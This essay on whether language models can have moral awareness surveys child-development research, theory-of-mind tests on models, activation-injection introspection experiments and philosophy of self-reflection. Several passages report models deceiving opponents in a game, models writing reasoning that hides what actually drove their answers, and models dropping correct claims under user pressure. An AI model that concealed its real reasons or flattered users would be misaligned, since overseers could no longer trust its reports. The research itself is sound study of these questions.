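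The pronoun test gave nearly the opposite result. After only 50 steps of feedback training, asking models to avoid stereotypes worked in those with at least 22 billion parameters but not in smaller ones, and further training made no clear difference. In the other two experiments, training affected the bigger models most. Size therefore seems to have limited what feedback training could achieve in these models, but Phi-3 shows that different training can produce the same ability in a much smaller model.

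Later studies contain less evidence on this point. Takemoto mostly left out models without feedback or instruction training because they often answer conversational questions unreliably. He found that a model's release date added nothing once he accounted for its size. This is at most weak evidence that improvements in training matter little, because 95 percent of his models came out within a short period, 2024 to 2025. He also had to rely on published estimates of size for many commercial models.

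Zhu and Lazar's figures suggest that training matters a good deal. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, scored about 54 percent on the dilemmas. Qwen 3.5, a newer model with 9 billion parameters, scored 72 percent on a larger set of the same dilemmas, slightly above GPT-5.4 and just below Claude Opus 4.6. The two small models are almost the same size, so size can't explain most of the difference. Zhu and Lazar think that models acquire moral concepts mainly in pre-training, and that post-training teaches them to select the relevant ones and organise an answer. Better pre-training text could also have helped the newer model.

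The comparison weakens any forecast that relies on size alone. Complexity may still matter, since the newer model may well coordinate more considerations than the older one. The newest models in Zhu and Lazar's comparison date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better still. But their developers will probably have changed the size, the training text, the feedback and the amount of reasoning at once, so a higher score won't show which change made the difference.

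## Whether moral awareness requires understanding other minds

Regardless of its size and training, a language model may be unable to detect some wrongs if it cannot understand what others believe, want, intend and feel. This ability is called theory of mind.

Suppose a hotel clerk tells a guest that her accessible room is still reserved, although he has just given it to someone else. An observer who tracks only rooms and bookings can tell that the statement is false, but not that it is a lie. To recognise the lie, the observer has to represent that the clerk knew the room was taken and wanted the guest to believe otherwise. Consent also depends on a person's state of mind. A guest who signs a form has agreed to its terms only if she roughly understood them and signed willingly, and an observer can't tell either from the signature alone. A failed attempt to harm someone may leave no trace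 outside the mind of the person who made it.

Blame depends on what a person knew, meant to do and could have prevented. Psychological theories of blame, which *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies to language models, use these factors to explain why people judge similar outcomes differently. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about when ignorance is an excuse. According to *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025), people can have a full excuse if they believed the relevant fact to be false or had never considered it. To judge whether a client who took an accessible room has such an excuse, one must first work out what the client thought.

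Recognizing other moral features takes less understanding of other minds. A child can see that someone is bleeding or crying without knowing what anyone believes, and can learn a rule against hitting. The case of the last accessible room also takes little mind reading, because the guest needs the room whether or not she knows it is at risk, and the front desk has stated her need in a note.

Recognising what is wrong with deceit requires theory of mind almost by definition. It is an open question whether recognising what is wrong with causing injury or visible distress also requires it, and much of the evidence comes from children.

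### Where will Sally look?

In the best-known test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Most children under four say the box, where the marble really is.

This is a first-order false-belief task, since it asks what one person believes about the world. A second-order task asks what one person believes about another person's belief. In the usual story, two children see an ice-cream van in the park. Someone later tells each of them separately that the van has moved to the church, and neither finds out that the other has heard. The correct answer to where the first child thinks the second will go for ice cream is the park, although both children know the van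 is at the church.

Second-order beliefs also matter morally. A hotel clerk may fail to tell a guest that her room is no longer available because he thinks she already knows. He may have been careless, but he did not deliberately keep the information from her.

### Intentions and outcomes

*Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) reviews the research since Piaget's story of the broken cups. Even three-year-olds can take intentions into account if the task is simple enough. But when intention and outcome conflict, as in an accident or a failed attempt to hurt someone, children don't rely mainly on intentions until they are about four or five.

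Infants seem to respond to intentions as well as outcomes. Nine-month-olds grow more impatient with an adult who won't hand over a toy than with one who tries and can't. In one puppet study, eight-month-olds showed no preference between a puppet that helped and one that tried to help but failed. If these findings are right, concern with intentions is present in infancy, hidden at age three and visible again at five.

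Margoni and Surian think the concern is present from infancy. A three-year-old answering a question must hold back the obvious response, that the cups are broken, and choose a less obvious one. The mental skills this requires, called executive function, are still immature at that age. Infants need them less because researchers only watch where they look or reach. On the rival view, preschoolers acquire a new concept of wrongdoing, and what infants have is simpler.

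The evidence for the infant side of the U-shaped curve looks weaker now than it did in 2016. The large ManyBabies4 study has since found no preference for helpers over hinderers, and several laboratories have failed to reproduce findings that infants understand false beliefs. The later shift towards intentions is much better established. It comes at about the age when children start to pass the Sally-Anne test, but much else changes then too, including self-control.

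*Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* (Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding, 2016) proposes a model of moral judgment that separates emotional reactions, theory of mind and self-control. Suppose Mr Blue, on a swing, hits Mr Red. Mr Red's pain upsets us automatically, and we connect it with Mr Blue because he caused it. If Mr Blue had his back turned, excusing him takes theory of mind to work out that he didn't mean it, and then self-control to restrain our first reaction. If he aims at Mr Red and misses, there is no pain to react to, so we can condemn him only by working out what he wanted.

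On this model, people with weaker theory of mind should judge accidental harm harshly and failed attempts to harm leniently. Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018), in *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, found only the first pattern when they compared 35 adolescents who had lived in institutions with 22 raised by their families. The institutionalised group judged accidents more harshly, and those with lower theory-of-mind scores tended to be harsher. The two groups judged failed attempts similarly, but a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. Another limitation is that the theory-of-mind test asked participants to read feelings from photographs of eyes, which is quite different from working out what a person knew.

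### Autistic children

Many autistic children fail false-belief tasks at ages when most other children pass. If recognising any wrong required understanding false beliefs, these children would have trouble telling right from wrong in general, but they don't. In 1996 James Blair found that autistic children distinguished moral rules from conventional ones whether or not they could pass such tasks. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* (Fadda, Parisi and colleagues, 2016) reviews the studies.

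To check whether autistic children were only reacting to a victim's tears, Alan Leslie and colleagues added a story in which a character does nothing wrong but a "cry baby" gets upset anyway. Autistic children who failed false-belief tasks still told this apart from a real offence, so they had evidently recognised something about wrongdoing beyond someone crying.

This is good evidence that a child can recognise basic wrongs without understanding false beliefs. It is weaker evidence that a child can do so without any theory of mind, because a child who fails the Sally-Anne test may still understand that other people want things and feel pain.

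Some studies, but not all, find that autistic and non-autistic people make different moral judgments when intentions and outcomes conflict. In a 2011 experiment by Joseph Moran and colleagues, autistic adults did as well as others on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe and intend, but gave less weight to innocent intentions when judging someone who had caused harm.

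Fadda and colleagues gave 30 autistic boys and 30 non-autistic boys, aged about 11 on average, the ice-cream van test and a story about two girls. In the story, Margherita plays with scissors for fun while her mother is out and cuts a small hole in her dress. Lucia cuts a big hole while making her mother a present. The boys said which girl was naughtier and why. The table shows how many gave a reason based on intentions.

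| | Failed the ice-cream van task | Passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic boys | 4 of 25 | 2 of 5 |
| Other boys | 7 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

In both groups, boys who passed were more likely to mention intentions, but the numbers are too small to rely on. Eleven boys who failed also mentioned them, which isn't surprising, since seeing that Lucia meant well doesn't require second-order beliefs. The scoring is also debatable. A boy was counted as less mature if he called both girls naughty because neither had an adult with her, although both had broken that rule. Fadda and colleagues suggest that autistic children often rely on rules they have learned from others, which would explain why they do well on ordinary offences and less well on accidents.

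Moral judgment can also influence mind reading. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 percent said he had harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped, only 23 percent said he had helped intentionally. Preschoolers' judgments of intention shift in a similar way. A correlation between theory of mind and moral judgment therefore doesn't show which depends on the other.

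The evidence on children best fits the view that moral awareness depends partly on understanding other minds. Children can recognise that hitting is wrong without understanding false beliefs, but they need some understanding of other minds to excuse an accident or condemn a failed attempt. They also need self-control to apply that understanding when they can see the damage.

### Mind reading without kindness

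Theory of mind can't be sufficient for moral awareness, because liars need it too. In 2015 Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues taught three-year-olds about false beliefs. None of the children had lied before in a hiding game that rewarded lying, but many began to after the training. People with psychopathy can also often work out what others think without being moved by it.

Theory of mind is weakly linked to kindness in children. In 2016, Kana Imuta and colleagues combined 76 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between theory of mind and helping, sharing or comforting, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between children. Theory of mind does seem to help children decide whom to be kind to. Margoni and Surian describe an experiment in which toddlers chose to help an adult who had tried and failed to give them a toy rather than one who had refused.

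### Do language models track beliefs?

Early results for language models were contradictory. In a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski gave models forty newly written false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old would. But Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to such tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of these changes. A bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly predicts that someone who finds it will expect chocolate. When the bag is transparent, so that anyone can see the popcorn, the model may still give the same answer.

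Newer models are much harder to fool. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models that reason in writing. The models were nearly perfect on first- and second-order tasks and handled most of a new set of altered stories, but they almost always failed two kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and someone moves it to a suitcase while he is out. The models predicted that he would look on the chest, though presumably he would see the flower as soon as he walked in. De Haan and colleagues think written reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they could already sometimes reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

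Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in a model with 14 billion parameters. By copying the output of single heads from one story to another and checking how the model's answer changed, they found a group of heads that signals when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Largely the same heads respond when a photograph is out of date or a variable in a computer program keeps an old value. A signal taken from the photograph stories changed the model's answers about beliefs as strongly as one taken from the belief stories.

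This mechanism looks general enough to work on unfamiliar stories, which is some evidence against pure memorisation. But an out-of-date photograph has not been wronged, whereas a guest with an out-of-date belief about her room may have been. A model that represents both in much the same way needs something more to recognise the difference. (Sahin and colleagues leave open that the model also does some processing specific to beliefs.)

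### Acting on a belief

Stating what someone believes is easier than acting on that knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested functional theory of mind in 28 models with a team game. Characters move objects between containers while others enter and leave the room. At the end, one character has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns a point. The model can give up half a point to tell that character something, or pass. It should give up the half point only when the character is a teammate who has missed a change.

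Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance unless they could reason in writing first. Some newer models matched the ten human players without written reasoning, at least in keeping track of what others knew. When Ackerman asked six models directly what a misinformed teammate believed, they were right 99.7 percent of the time. Yet capable models averaged only 64 percent when they had to decide whether to correct a teammate. Given a list of who believed what, they reached 97 percent, so they could follow the game and respond correctly to a false belief once it was stated.

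When they reasoned in writing, the best models were almost perfect. They also began to lie to their opponents, sometimes giving up half a point to mislead one who would otherwise have answered correctly. The rules allowed this, so it wasn't misconduct, but it shows how easily the same ability can be used to deceive. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman thinks may reflect character training.

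### From belief to judgment

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to connecting a model's theory of mind with its judgment of conduct. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models have to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models; guessing would score 50. A later version of the paper added GPT-5, which is included in the table.

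| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

Scores far below 50 percent mean that a model is consistently wrong. GPT-4o correctly answers that Mary can't see the mould but still usually judges her unreasonable for buying the chips, much as a young child blames someone for an accident. When Gu and colleagues included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what Mary knew in the prompt, its judgment score rose from 25 to 84 percent, while GPT-4o's reached only 42 percent.

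"Reasonable" is ambiguous, and a model might take the question to be whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea, which could explain some of the low scores. "Unreasonable" is also a milder verdict than "wrong", and many of the stories involve no wrongdoing. Still, the question requires judging a person by what she knew, as does excusing someone who has done harm unknowingly.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried to close the gap in three smaller models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. For Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, a reminder of what the character knew raised correct predictions of behaviour from 29 to 63 percent. Showing it solved examples raised them to 66 percent but lowered its judgment score from 26 to 14. Evidently, a model can get better at predicting what people will do without judging it more fairly. The exact figures depend on the method,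 however, since Gu and colleagues had scored the same model at 55 percent on judgment. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

Models can also reach human-like verdicts while attributing different motives to people. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a doctor who finds fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Like people, most of the models rated the doctor more favourably for reporting it. But people didn't see the doctor who reported it as any keener to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards colleagues. Every model rated that doctor's wish to help as stronger, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and there was no consistent rise in the models' ratings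 of hostility.

Nobody can say who is right about an imaginary doctor, and the models may be more charitable. But charity is a problem when someone's motives really are bad. A booking assistant that readily assumes people mean well could accept the clerk's lie that the guest's room is safe.

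## Whether moral awareness requires self-reflection

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks morality begins when someone asks why they are about to act. Someone who can tell what everyone else believes and wants may still never ask this question.

### Stepping back from an impulse

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard contrasts people with other animals. An animal that sees something frightening runs away. Its attention is on the danger, not on its own fear. A person can also notice that she is afraid and that the fear is making her want to run. She then has to decide whether her fear is a good reason to run.

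Korsgaard concludes that a creature that can step back like this needs reasons it can endorse, whereas other animals never face the question of whether they are justified. (She doesn't infer that animals matter less, and has written a book arguing that people have duties to them.) In 2010 she called the capacity normative self-government. Fleig-Goldstein quotes her definition in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (2026). It includes considering the possible grounds of one's actions and asking "whether they constitute good reasons".

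Harry Frankfurt had described a similar structure in terms of desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to quit, while the other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called the second addict a "wanton", and thought that animals and very young children were wantons too.

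Frankfurt was explaining what it is to be a person, and he allowed that desires about desires may have nothing to do with morality. A contract killer, for example, might want his greed to overcome his squeamishness. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. Korsgaard's account answers this objection better because, for her, stepping back from a desire ends in a judgment about reasons.

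### Acting well without examining one's reasons

Mark Rowlands thinks an animal can act for moral reasons without self-reflection. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he distinguishes moral agents, who are responsible for what they do, from moral subjects, who at least sometimes act for moral reasons. A dog that comforts a distressed companion could be a moral subject if its concern reliably responds to the companion's suffering, which is what makes comforting it good. The dog doesn't need to be able to think about its concern or ask whether that concern is good.

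Rowlands also doubts that reflection gives people the control that animals lack. Suppose a dog's sympathy simply causes it to act kindly. When a person examines her sympathy and approves of it, something in her mind caused the approval too, so her thoughts about her impulses can control her just as an impulse can control the dog.

Reflection can also make people worse. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner. When he thinks it over, he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, and he decides he must be wicked because he can't do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck acts for the right reason, Jim's humanity, even though he would reject that reason if he examined it.

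Rousse's *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (2026) defends a view closer to Korsgaard's. A cat learns to expect food when it hears a tin opener, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence of food. Its expectations produce responses, but it has no standpoint from which to assess them as reasons. Rousse considers the objection that this makes human life sound too intellectual, and replies that people needn't deliberate constantly. They only have to be able to defend or revise an attitude when somebody challenges it or when habit fails them.

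If moral awareness means recognising that something counts morally, Rowlands has a better case than Korsgaard. The young children in Turiel's studies probably didn't examine their own principles before condemning hitting. The case for animals is weaker, since a rat that frees another may only want the squeaking to stop. Korsgaard's argument is most convincing about the further ability to find fault with something one already treats as a reason. Darwin's imaginary hive bees had a conscience, but would have needed this ability to question killing their brothers.

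### Monitoring, reporting and revising

People use "self-reflection" for at least three abilities, which the hotel booking assistant could have in any combination:

- Monitoring performance means keeping track of how well one is doing. The assistant does this when it checks whether a payment went through, or estimates the chance that it misread a date.
- Reporting internal states accurately means saying truthfully what is going on inside. The assistant does this if it says that it took the accessible room for the commission, and the commission really was what decided it.
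- Revising one's standards means changing what one counts as a reason. The assistant does this if it concludes that speed should not outweigh a stranger's need, and treats later bookings accordingly.

Korsgaard's argument depends on the ability to revise one's standards and on some awareness of one's own motives, since nobody can question an impulse they haven't noticed. This awareness doesn't guarantee revision, because a con artist may know exactly what motivates him and see nothing to change. Most experiments measure monitoring or reporting rather than revision, probably because researchers can check those against a known answer.

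### Teaching children to avoid a trap

If self-monitoring improves moral judgment, teaching it to children should change how they judge. In *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training*, Gvozdic, Moutier and colleagues (2016) tried this with French children aged 5 to 8, using training in metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

The children watched silent cartoons in which Mr Red gets hurt near a swing. In one version he stumbles by himself, and in others the person on the swing hits him, either by accident or on purpose. The children said who was good or bad, whom they would play with and whom they would give a present to. The researchers compared the answers to measure how much each child cared about who caused the harm and who intended it. Before any training, the children gave the two roughly equal weight, leaning slightly towards cause,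 while adults cared mainly about intention.

An experimenter then told each child a story about a boy who trips while throwing a ball and hits his friend on the head. There were three kinds of training:

- The control group heard only that people give different answers about whether the boy is mean, and why.
- The intention group also heard repeated reminders to think about what the boy had wanted to do.
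- The warning group heard the same reminders, plus warnings about a "trap", which was to look only at the friend getting hurt. The experimenter laid a picture of a grey cage over that part of the story.

Only the warning group changed its judgments of the cartoons. These children changed how they weighed cause against intention, and a change this large would be rare if the training had no effect (p = 0.01). Afterwards they leaned towards intention, though that preference was uncertain (p = 0.09).

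The samples were small, with 24 children in each group. Gvozdic and colleagues also excluded 2 children from the control group, 12 from the intention group and 15 from the warning group because they couldn't repeat the main points of their training. The children left in the warning group may therefore have been unusually good at learning from instructions. The groups had given similar judgments beforehand, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

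Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that moral awareness requires self-reflection. The children could already tell an accident from an attack before the training. The warning seems to have helped them give that difference more weight, by teaching them to watch for a reaction that might mislead them. This is a form of monitoring, but it didn't require them to question their own standards, because the experimenter had told them which answer to prefer.

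### Planting a thought in a language model

A language model's training text includes many descriptions people have written of their own thoughts, so a model can talk fluently about its inner life whether or not it has any access to it. To test for access, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model before they ask the model to describe it.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to arrange this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model read a request to talk about, say, bread, and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly represents bread. He then added it to the model's activations, *h*, during an unrelated conversation:

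*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. He told the model that he might plant a thought in this way and asked whether it noticed one.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey planted nothing, the models he tested that were in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials. The correct answers often came immediately, before the model could have inferred the concept from its own text.

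The results depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers from Opus 4.1 suggested introspection. If a model rarely examines itself without being prompted, its introspection would be of limited use for catching its own bad motives.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If he had planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, it tended to say the word was intended and give a reason. So the model's answer drew on its earlier state, but the reason was made up.

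Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main test with 821 concepts on two large models whose parameters are public. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used a smaller model, Gemma 3, and looked for the parts of the network responsible. The table gives both papers' results, and each of Lederman and Mahowald's figures is for the layer that gave the best result.

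| Source | Model | Noticed a planted thought | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

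The models could report that something had happened more often than they could name the planted concept. When Qwen3 named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about 75 percent of the time, whichever concept the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a theory of human introspection that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed in 1977. People, too, can be sincere but mistaken about why they did something. When Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings, the shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right but explained their choice by its quality.

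The results for Gemma 3 suggest that training hides some of the ability. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts, and removing the part of the network's activity associated with refusals made the model much more likely to report one. But training also seems to create the ability. Before post-training, the same model reported a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model gained the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Instructions also affect performance. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model that had read an explanation of how introspection might work detected 39.9 percent of planted concepts, with false alarms in 0.8 percent of trials.

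### Reasons to doubt the reports

A planted thought might simply make a model more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found this bias in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Planting a thought made the model more inclined to say that it noticed one, and equally more inclined to say that the Moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey had checked for this bias in Claude and hadn't found it. Lederman and Mahowald found little of it on plain factual questions, but at one setting Qwen3 claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to notice a planted thought more often.

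Hahami and colleagues therefore used a test in which a bias towards answering "yes" gives no advantage. They planted a concept in one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At the most favourable settings, a 3-billion-parameter model was right about 65 percent of the time and an 8-billion-parameter model about 88 percent (chance is 20 percent). A 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. The ability seems to emerge with size, but training also had a large effect. On a harder version with ten sentences, averaged over many settings, training on the task raised the smallest model's score from 9.6 to 60.6 percent. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 16.8 percent without that training.

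Other researchers question whether any of this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their internal states from changes to the text they were reading. Such a model may notice that something is odd without recognising that the oddity is in its own thinking. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers more support for introspection. It describes an experiment that altered a model's internal states but not the visible text, and identifies components that affect whether the model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states, but the model could still be using a general detector of oddities.

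Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that introspection should tell a model more about itself than an outsider could learn with the same effort. They asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models asked to write a "crazy" sentence then generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting, a guess that anyone reading the sentence could have made.

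Some models do pass a test of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that same behaviour could. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran many of the planted-thought experiments, called the overall results "fairly messy", and concluded that other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection. He adds that only the companies that built the most promising models can examine them directly.

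These experiments are also only loosely related to morality. It is much easier to check whether a model notices the concept of bread than whether it notices that a commission, rather than the client's comfort, decided a booking. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a more closely related result. A planted "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name the state without error. Without that training, however, it hardly ever reported the state more often than in matched control trials. If something similar is true of greed or favouritism, a model could act on a motive that it never mentions when asked. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's account of a decision uses the same internal computation as the decision itself. This would be more relevant to morality than testing whether a model can name planted words.

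### Why written reasoning can mislead

A model's written reasoning may not fully show why it gave its answer. The text does affect the answer, but the network also does a lot of computation between one word and the next, and the text need not reflect all of it. The answer may already be fixed before the written reasoning begins. Training can also favour reasoning that reads well, whether or not it is complete.

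In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced the answer. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a test about stereotypes, models used the same weak evidence differently depending on which person it concerned, and their explanations didn't mention the stereotype. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for two models that write out their reasoning. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned using it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent.

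Anthropic's later paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that may contain some of the missing reasoning. A pattern can be active while Claude works on a problem even if Claude never writes the word. Claude can report on these patterns when asked, but is less able to report on the rest of its processing.

So if the booking assistant writes a page of careful reasoning about the guest in the wheelchair, that is some evidence that it considered her, but weak evidence that she affected its decision. Changing the facts about her and seeing whether the decision changes would still be a better test.

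### Commitment without introspection

Fleig-Goldstein, a philosopher at Brown University, proposes a way to test for moral commitment that doesn't rely on what a system reports about itself. He thinks being committed to a norm is different from usually following it. People committed to honesty sometimes lie, but they accept criticism for it and try to do better. His test is whether a system keeps finding the best available way to meet the norm when its internal limits change, an ability he calls meta-reflection.

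A chess program may have a rule of thumb that works very well when it can look five moves ahead. If it keeps that rule when someone lets it look fifty moves ahead, it lacks the ability to adjust its methods to its own capacities. A program with this ability would switch to a method that makes better use of the extra lookahead. It would also adapt if someone reduced its memory, instead of breaking down.

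The same idea gives a measure of how strong a commitment is. One vegan gives up when she is very hungry or when refusing would be rude. Another gives up only when she is starving on a desert island. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the sets of conditions under which two systems fail, the first has the stronger commitment when

*B*₁ ⊊ *B*₂,

which means that the first fails only in conditions where the second also fails, and the second fails in some others too. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. Someone who eats meat only to be polite and someone who eats it only when a restaurant offers nothing else fail in different conditions, so neither is more committed.

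The test can also distinguish a person who breaks her own rule from one whose rule has an exception. Suppose two vegans would both eat meat to survive, but only one thinks that doing so would be wrong. Fleig-Goldstein predicts that more willpower might change what that vegan does but would make no difference to the other, who already lives up to her own standard.

This proposal is practical because an engineer can restrict an assistant's memory or time and see whether it still protects other guests. With less memory, a committed assistant might start writing itself notes about those guests. Fleig-Goldstein claims that passing such tests is necessary and sufficient for commitment. The sufficiency claim seems too strong. A human body keeps its temperature steady by sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold, and it compensates for many kinds of damage, but it isn't committed to 37 °C the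 way a person is committed to honesty.

Meta-reflection also doesn't require the ability to question one's ends, which Korsgaard's argument needs. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to any end, including winning at chess. A machine committed to making paperclips could do very well on his test, changing its methods every time someone altered its memory, without ever evaluating whether paperclips were worth making.

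### Making up one's mind

Rousse thinks that much of the discussion of machine self-awareness confuses observing one's own mind with making up one's mind. If someone asks whether you believe a food truck is closed, you normally answer by looking at the truck and deciding whether it is closed, not by examining your own mind. He thinks many desires work the same way. Someone who wants to learn the drums because it seems worthwhile will lose the desire if they stop thinking it worthwhile.

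People sometimes learn about their own attitudes by observation. A manager might discover from her hiring record that she is biased against older applicants, although she sincerely rejects the idea that they are worse at the job. A model that correctly named every planted thought would be in a similar position. It would be what Rousse calls an expert witness to its own mind, but it could still have no control over what it thinks.

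He suggests that an artificial system would need to do four things to answer for its beliefs: keep track of the claims it has committed itself to, notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence, care about getting things right, and revise a claim because it has turned out to be false. He argues that current language models do not meet these requirements. They often give up a correct answer as soon as a user objects, and training with human feedback encourages this. He thinks a model that writes "You are right, I was mistaken" is producing a suitable reply rather than withdrawing a belief.

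Giving in to pressure is good evidence that a model lacks commitment, but some models resist better than others, and developers can reduce the tendency. Rousse also objects that a model can't carry a revised view from one conversation into the next, but developers can let an agent keep notes between conversations. His requirement that a system care about the truth is harder to test, because a system that had merely learned to defend its claims and correct its errors might behave the same way.

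Moral self-correction, in which a model gives a less biased answer when asked to, doesn't meet his conditions either, because the request supplies the standard. A better experiment would give a booking agent a standard that works badly in some cases, such as assigning the accessible room to whoever books first, and let it discover those cases itself. If the agent could revise its standards, it would handle later bookings differently without being told to. It would also keep the new rule when a client merely complained, but reconsider it when a client pointed out a guest whom the rule had harmed.

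## Whether moral awareness can be learned from feedback

A client's complaint and the news that a guest was harmed are both feedback, but a booking assistant could learn very different things from them. Children can also learn different things from feedback. Suppose a boy bites his sister and his father sends him to his room. The boy may learn that biting brings punishment, which gives him no reason to hold back when his father is out. He may learn that people dislike biting, and so avoid it around anyone who might find out, along with many harmless things that people also dislike. Or he may learn that biting is wrong because it hurts her. Then he can work out that pinching is wrong too, without ever having been told off for it.

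The same scolding for biting could teach three boys different lessons, and all three might then behave equally well at dinner. Only the boy who has learned why biting is wrong has become aware of something morally relevant.

### How children get past punishment

When Piaget asked young children what a lie was, they called it a "naughty word" and could say little about why they shouldn't lie except that it was forbidden. Older children explained that a lie deceives someone. According to *Moral Development and Education*, Piaget attributed this change partly to children's growing ability to take another point of view and partly to their spending more time with other children. Adults have power over children, so a child who disagrees with a parent usually gives in and never needs to find out what the rule is for. Two friends who disagree about a game have to find terms they both think are fair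 if they want to keep playing.

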